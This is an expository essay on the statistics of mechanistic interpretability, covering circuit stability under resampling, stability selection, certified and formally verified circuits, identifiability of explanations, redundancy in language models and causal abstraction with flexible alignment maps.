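Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets this standard. Reporting the overlap is a good idea, but a fixed threshold has drawbacks. The overlap measure counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core can fail because its peripheral edges vary, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. A useless circuit can also pass, since a method that returned the same 20 edges for every dataset would score 1. On new agreement datasets, the Llama circuits reach 0.80 even though they disagree with the model on 77% of prompts.

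### Whether the bootstrap exaggerates

Circuits found on new datasets overlap more than circuits found on bootstrap resamples. The overlaps should be similar, because a bootstrap resample is supposed to imitate a new dataset. Méloux and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in the kind of prompt. But new datasets contain sampling noise too, so this does not explain the gap.

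The comparison is confounded for indirect object identification. The Llama circuits' errors fell from about two thirds to about a fifth on new data, so something other than resampling must have changed. In the five rows for the other two tasks, where the errors are similar, the mean overlap still rises from 0.62 to 0.76. Either larger new datasets or a weakness of the bootstrap could produce such a gap.

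Repeated prompts, which people sometimes blame for problems with resampling, are harmless when the quantity being estimated is an average. Drawing $n$ prompts with replacement misses any particular prompt with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%, so a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. But the repeated prompts have extra weight, and the resampled average varies about as much as an average over $n$ new prompts would.

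Averages from new datasets scatter around the true value, while bootstrap averages scatter around the average of the original dataset, which already contains an error. If the researcher then uses a threshold to select edges, this can distort how often an edge is included in the circuit.

Suppose the averages follow bell curves and the threshold is fixed. If an edge's true average is two standard errors above the threshold, two new datasets give different results for it 4% of the time, but two bootstrap resamples of the same dataset do so 11% of the time. Resampling also includes edges far below the threshold more often. An edge three standard errors below is included 0.13% of the time with a new dataset and 1.7% of the time with a bootstrap resample, averaged over original datasets. If GPT-2 small had 1,000 such edges, a new dataset would add one or two of them to the circuit, and a resample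 about 17.

For an edge exactly at the threshold, the error goes the other way. Two new datasets give different results on whether to include the edge half the time, but two bootstrap resamples do so only a third of the time. The share of resamples that include the edge is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, even with a larger dataset. One researcher might find the edge in 95% of resamples and another in 10%, when the correct figure is 50%.

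The bootstrap therefore probably overstates instability when a small circuit competes with thousands of weak edges, as it does here. Researchers who can generate prompts from templates don't need the bootstrap, because they can generate new datasets and repeat the search.

### Circuits from new data

A method can find very different circuits when it is run on new data. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times on newly drawn prompts for a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in a sequence. ACDC removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output probabilities by less than a set amount. The mean overlap between the circuits fell from 0.795 in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, to 0.385 in the largest, with 1.4 billion.

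Part of this decline comes from circuit size. The circuits contain about 31% of the edges in the smallest model and 3% in the largest, so random sets of the same size would overlap by about 0.18 and 0.01, respectively. Most of the decline remains after allowing for this chance overlap.

The circuits nevertheless worked about equally well. On the test prompts from another run, a circuit's accuracy was between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on its own. Keeping the edges that appeared in most of the runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend this kind of majority vote. Their results make it unsafe to infer different mechanisms from different edges. (The next section discusses circuits that would remain equally good with unlimited data.)

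Some of the disagreement is ordinary sampling error. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracted 20 circuits per image class from vision transformers at each of five dataset sizes, from 8 to 128 images. The circuits overlapped more with each increase in dataset size.

A better scoring rule can also help find the same circuit again. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient, even if most of the change happens where the gradient is small. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 5. EAP-IG scores it 1 × 3 = 3. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. This is the amount by which the output changes through this activation.

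When an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP provably ranks the branches by the effect of patching them, while EAP-IG can get this ranking wrong. In a test on four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn without replacement from pools of about 10,000, the circuits CEAP found from different sets overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with comparable faithfulness.

### Different wording, different circuit

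If a model handles different prompts in different ways, the circuits found for those prompts will still disagree even with more data and better scores. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

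This does not necessarily contradict the overlap of 0.799 under paraphrase, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits found from whole datasets and did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. Averaging over a mixture of templates can produce a stable circuit that describes none of the templates well. Its stability depends on keeping the mixture the same.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports mean overlaps (Jaccard index) between 0.30 and 0.66 for circuits found on variants of the same task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for one variant of an entity-binding task had a faithfulness of only 39% on another variant, compared with 93% for that variant's own circuit. These two circuits overlapped by 0.46, more than the interchangeable circuits in the largest Pythia model did. Researchers can therefore distinguish harmless differences from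 important ones by testing each circuit on the other's prompts, but not from the Jaccard index alone.

### Keeping the edges that recur

Instead of asking whether the whole circuit is stable, a researcher can ask how often the search selects each edge. Statisticians have a method for this. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a selection method on many random subsamples, usually half the data, and keep the variables that it selects in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs. If each run selects $q$ of $p$ candidates on average, the expected number of false selections $V$ satisfies

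$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

With $\pi = 0.9$, the bound is 0.03 false edges for a search that selects 28 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges per run, and about 79 for a search that selects about 2,250 of the largest Pythia model's 80,581 edges per run.

The bound assumes that the method does at least as well as random guessing and that the irrelevant candidates are exchangeable. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that exchangeability means, in practice, that these candidates all have the same chance of selection. That is doubtful for edges in a network, because some carry larger signals than others and may get high scores more easily by chance.

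*Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids the problem by repeatedly splitting the data into two halves that share no examples. It bounds the expected number of selected variables that the method would normally have a low probability of selecting. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), this version needs neither assumption. The bound suits circuits because it doesn't require knowing which edges are truly irrelevant. The splits also provide a direct check on the bootstrap, since the overlap between circuits from the two halves shows how well circuits from new datasets of half the size would agree.

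These guarantees concern the search method rather than the model. If a gradient approximation overestimates an edge's importance on every prompt, that edge will appear in every run and count as stable.

### Certificates against changes to the dataset

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) also repeat the search on random parts of the data, but offer a different guarantee. They delete each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, run any discovery method on the rest, and do this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if statistical tests show that its inclusion rate is above a threshold $\tau$. They rule it out if its exclusion rate is above $\tau$. Otherwise they abstain, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

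The certificate covers any $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, the random deletions remove every edited example, and the search then gives the same result as before. The inclusion rate can therefore fall by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps a majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \ge 1/2$, which gives

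$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used 50 images per class, $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, so $r = 1$. For GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts per task, they report certificates for 8 to 59 edits.

Anani and colleagues state as a theorem that the circuit stays the same after the edits, but their proof only shows that its components keep a majority. With the image settings, replacing one image could reduce a component's inclusion rate from 96% to 56%. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so the method would drop the component from the circuit.

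The certificates for 42 or more edits look doubtful for another reason. They use $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, which leaves an average of one of the 100 prompts per run and none in 37% of runs. An edge could then exceed a threshold of 0.85 or more only if the search selected it even with no data. Always keeping at least one prompt would avoid this, but the formula would no longer apply. The certificates for 8 or 9 edits avoid the problem because they use $p_{\text{del}} = 0.95$, which leaves about five prompts per run. Large datasets also avoid it. With 1,000 images per class, a certificate for 59 edits still leaves about ten images per run.

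Abstaining makes the circuits smaller. For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. For ResNet-101, an image classifier, certified circuits used 34% of the components and reached 95% accuracy. Ordinary circuits used 70% and reached 83%, and the full network reached 78%.

A circuit can outperform the full model because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. A "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. The main ImageNet test also reuses the images that Anani and colleagues used to find the circuits. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence that certification finds the right components. Comparing the certified circuits with a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs is more informative about the threshold. The certified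 circuits did better, so requiring strict agreement adds something beyond averaging.

A certificate for one edit also doesn't show whether another researcher would find the same circuit, because that researcher would probably use a different set of 50 images. Anani and colleagues report a mean overlap of 0.973 between repeated runs, but those runs all used the same images and differed only in the random deletions. In a more relevant test, they repeated the search on other image collections, such as images of objects in unusual settings. The certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, although both varied widely on one of the collections.

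### Proofs that cover a region of inputs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses verification programs to prove a different property, namely that a circuit stays close to the full model for every input in a continuous region. The method connects the network and a copy of the circuit to a shared input, then uses the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. The search starts from the whole network and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance.

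They compared this with a search that checked only sampled inputs. The table shows how long each search took and how many of its circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Image dataset | Sampled search | Verified search | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
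| TaxiNet (images for aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger. On MNIST, for example, they averaged about 16 neurons instead of 13. A circuit can pass every sampled check and still fail on an input very close to the samples, but the verified search rules this out within the region.

This proof covers changes to the inputs of a finished circuit, whereas the certificate of Anani and colleagues covers changes to the data the search starts from. A search that removes components in a different order, or starts from other reference images, can find a different circuit with an equally valid proof. Conversely, a component can be chosen in every repeated search and still belong to a circuit that fails on nearby inputs.

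The two approaches also differ in the size of model they can handle. Anani and colleagues' approach requires only that the discovery method can be run, and their largest model was GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters. They kept the computation for ResNet-101 to 2.4 times that of a single search by storing and reusing each image's scores. Verification requires analyzing every operation in the network, and the experiments used small image classifiers from the verification literature, with circuits averaging between 5 and 66 neurons or filters. Neither group tested a model as large as Llama 3.2, for which Méloux and colleagues found the least stable circuits.

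## When several explanations fit the evidence equally well

If repeated circuit searches disagree because of sampling error, larger datasets will make their results converge. But a model may contain several circuits that reproduce its behaviour equally well, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

### Identifiability

Suppose we want to know two numbers, $a$ and $b$, but can only take noisy measurements of their sum. A million measurements might put the sum at 5.000 ± 0.002, yet $a=1, b=4$ fits them exactly as well as $a=2, b=3$. The interval for the sum is tiny and the interval for $a$ is infinitely wide. Statisticians call a parameter $\theta$ *identifiable* if different values always lead to different distributions of observations:

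$$\theta_1 \ne \theta_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\theta_1} \ne P_{\theta_2}.$$

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. The researcher declares a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network (such as "what is the output if we set this neuron to zero?"), a class of permitted explanations, and a measure $D$ of the distance between a predicted answer and the real one. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

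$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{real answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big].$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest $L$, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. $L$ is an average over the whole population of questions, so sampling error does not affect whether the task is identifiable.

Their smallest example is a network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit keeps some nodes and sets the others to zero. The circuits {A} and {B} share no nodes, but both always give the right output. On 10,000 random inputs, each would score 100%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 99.96% to 100%. Testing a million inputs would narrow both intervals equally and still not distinguish the circuits.

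Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two nodes alike also produces a tie. It does help to force one node to 1 while the input is 0, as the researcher does in the last two rows of the table. A circuit that leaves a node out predicts that forcing that node has no effect.

| Run | Real output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
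|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=0$, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X=0$, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right every time. The network has two routes, and either one is enough. Two well-chosen interventions are sufficient to show this, which a million ordinary runs could not do.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common such ties are in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

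They searched in both directions that researchers use. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Starting from algorithms, they took two of the 56 ways they had listed to build XOR in a network of this depth. They looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps, meaning that swapping the neurons' values between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 different mappings in total.

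The numbers are large partly because XOR has only four possible inputs. A neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If we set the threshold between 0 and 1, the neuron computes OR, and if we set it between 1 and 2, it computes AND. Four inputs give little evidence against either interpretation. A more demanding behaviour should therefore leave fewer explanations, and it did in networks that had to compute several gates at once, up to about four.

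As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each would extend to a circuit for the whole network if the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit.

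### Redundancy in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for rival ones. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 repeatedly, each time penalising edges that earlier circuits had used. For the Mary and John task they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits share 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 4.1%), while random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

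Across 20 such searches, 7,382 edges occurred in at least one circuit, but only 11 occurred in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core, but their own results suggest that they do. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. The 11 shared edges alone are enough to answer over 90% of the prompts correctly, and three of them are enough for 86.7%. Removing those three from the circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that had to avoid them never found a circuit with accuracy above 80%.

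Chen and colleagues found good circuits without the three edges when they treated the two word orders as separate tasks. But if every sentence has the form "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to", a circuit can always output the first name without detecting which name occurs twice. The evidence fits a small shared core that many different sets of edges can complete.

Similar ambiguity affects single neurons. In Cammarata's essay on neurons, removing a group of 18 made Qwen3-32B answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. For each riddle and each of three smaller models, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the wrong answer to the riddle (such as "Simba"). Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets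 of the 12 neurons this way. Replacing all 12 changed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it.

Much of this happens because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 logits and each of the 12 neurons can remove 0.5. Any five neurons are then enough, and there is no fact about which five are responsible. If the lead is 4, nine are needed, and any two groups of nine out of 12 must overlap. Yavuz's results follow this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 but in only 4 of 13 with a larger lead, although Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing the results for one model.

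Some redundancy becomes visible only after part of the model is disabled. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads in GPT-2 small came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. When they disabled an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

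Removing a layer that directly adds 1 logit to the answer may lower the answer's logit by only 0.3, because other parts of the model compensate. Both numbers can be exact. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that normally produces the effect or the parts that compensate for its loss are responsible for the answer.

Part of this compensation may happen even before any damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between their outputs was about −0.2, which means that the second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's output when the two outputs are equal in length. The correction grows with the size of the earlier output, so removing a layer also removes the correction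 to it. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain that model's backup heads.

### Causal abstraction with flexible maps

The 159 mappings in the XOR network passed a test based on *causal abstraction*, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if intervening on the network has the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm. For the Mary and John task, a candidate algorithm might first determine the word order and then pick the first or second name. The researcher looks for a part of the activation that represents word order, swaps it between two prompts, and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

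The researcher may first rewrite the activation in new coordinates, using an invertible function called an *alignment map*. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly under five assumptions:

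1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that each activation identifies the input that produced it, so a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table of the algorithm's intermediate results for every input. The third assumption ensures that, after a swap, the map can always return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

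In practice, even the fifth assumption was unnecessary. A flexible map reached almost perfect accuracy on the Mary and John task even in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot perform the task. Comparison with random networks would reveal this problem. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data. In one toy task, flexible maps stayed at around 50% accuracy for one of three algorithms, probably because the maps were too small. Maps trained on one set of names also failed on sentences with other names, as they would if they had memorised the names. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest also testing whether maps generalise to new inputs. This would exclude maps that only memorise names, but nobody has shown that it would leave a single explanation.

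### Reporting every explanation that fits

When a task is not identifiable, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the whole class of explanations that fit, instead of whichever one the search happened to return. With finite data, this becomes a confidence set, which contains every explanation that the data do not rule out. A Bayesian would report a *posterior*, a probability for each explanation given the data:

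$$P(e \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid e)\,P(e).$$

In the two-node network, suppose the explanations {A}, {B} and {A, B} each start with a probability of 1/3. Ordinary runs never change these probabilities, because all three explanations predict the same outputs. Forcing A to 1 eliminates {B} and leaves the other two at 1/2 each. Forcing B to 1 then leaves only {A, B}.

A posterior makes the ambiguity explicit but cannot resolve it, because explanations that predict the same data keep the relative odds they had in the prior. If one researcher starts with odds of nine to one for {A} over {B} and another starts with the reverse, they will disagree just as much after a million ordinary runs.

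A list of 45,543 explanations is also useless to a reader. It is more helpful to report what they all share, such as a component that occurs in every one, or to report the range of effects attributed to that component.

Researchers should check that circuits are interchangeable before pooling them. Bayat Makou and colleagues think that repeated searches draw from a class of circuits with different structures but the same function, and the circuits they found in Pythia were interchangeable. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

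### Allowing fewer explanations

Researchers can also narrow the class of permitted explanations. Allowing only linear maps excludes the lookup tables in Sutter and colleagues' proof. The result then depends on the assumption that the network encodes the concept linearly, which is doubtful for some concepts. Researchers should state this as an assumption, because the experiment did not establish it.

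Simplicity rules out fewer explanations than it seems to. It cannot break the tie between A and B, and choosing the sparsest circuits in the XOR networks still left more than one explanation. It would also be odd to reject an entirely different algorithm because it needs one extra neuron.

The explanation also depends on the choice of units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but inconsistent, whereas circuits made of whole components are consistent but share most of their MLP blocks with circuits for unrelated tasks. The component circuits are therefore hardly specific to a task, and using only components would produce stable explanations that reveal little about it.

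Developers can also restrict the model itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) fixes a library of concepts before training and forces the model to compute its output through them. Every training run then uses the same concepts, which makes explanations of different runs comparable. This method does not help with existing models, and two concepts in the library could still carry the same information.

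### Explanations for a purpose

Pragmatists doubt that a unique explanation is needed. They consider an explanation of a network good enough if it lets researchers predict and control the network's behaviour. For comparison, Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

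The two-node network shows why the purpose has to be specific. The circuit {A} perfectly predicts the output on ordinary inputs, but removing A will not switch the behaviour off, because B still produces it. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability therefore needs to find every sufficient route, while monitoring that ability may need only one reliable signal.

Control can also be narrower than it first appears. Yavuz's neuron groups had similar effects on rephrased versions of the same riddle but much weaker effects on other riddles. Anyone claiming that the neurons control the model's answer therefore needs to specify which questions the claim covers.

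Stating what an explanation will be used for turns many identification problems into ordinary estimation problems. For example, "the average fall in accuracy when we delete this circuit" has a single value, and the interval for a bounded mean applies to it. But two explanations can do equally well on every tested use and still give different predictions in a new situation. That is a serious limitation for anyone who studies a model's internals to anticipate behaviour that tests have not revealed.

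### Looking for the true mechanism

A realist holds that the network computes its answer in one particular way and that better interventions will reveal it. Researchers know every weight and can record every activation, so the full computation is not in doubt, but they don't know whether one simplified description of it is better than all the others.

Better interventions can often eliminate some of the explanations. In one of Yavuz's experiments, Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%. This could mean either that the neurons carry information about the answer or that they supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs whatever the question is. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, which eliminates the first explanation.

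Stricter criteria also help. Chen and colleagues also used edge pruning to find circuits. The least similar pair had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when circuits only had to prefer the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

If at least one permitted explanation answers every question exactly, asking more questions can only shrink the set of explanations that do so, and permitting more explanations can only enlarge it. A realist therefore has to ask more questions and also permit fewer explanations. If alignment maps are unrestricted, even testing every possible swap between inputs would not rule out any of the algorithms. Méloux and colleagues point out that identifiability matters most to realists, because evidence can reveal the true mechanism only if it rules out the false ones.

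### Whether statistics comes too early

A critic could say that this rigour is premature because researchers do not agree on what "mechanism", "feature" or "importance" means. A narrow interval around a badly chosen quantity also makes that quantity look more meaningful than it is. The critic is right about exploratory work. Someone looking for hypotheses does not need a confidence interval for each idea, and Méloux and colleagues exclude such work from their recommendations.

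But careful measurement is one of the ways scientists settle their concepts. In the 1840s, before physicists had an accepted theory of temperature, Victor Regnault compared different kinds of thermometer. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass gave different readings, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. That was a reason to prefer air thermometers as a standard, but only because Regnault knew that the mercury thermometers disagreed by more than his measurement error.

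Interpretability researchers have learned about their own concepts in the same way. Méloux and colleagues could count rival explanations, and Sutter and colleagues could prove their theorem, only because others had defined circuit error and causal abstraction exactly. Asiaee used confidence sequences to show that two measures of fidelity really do give different results for the same reduced network, so researchers have to decide which one they mean.
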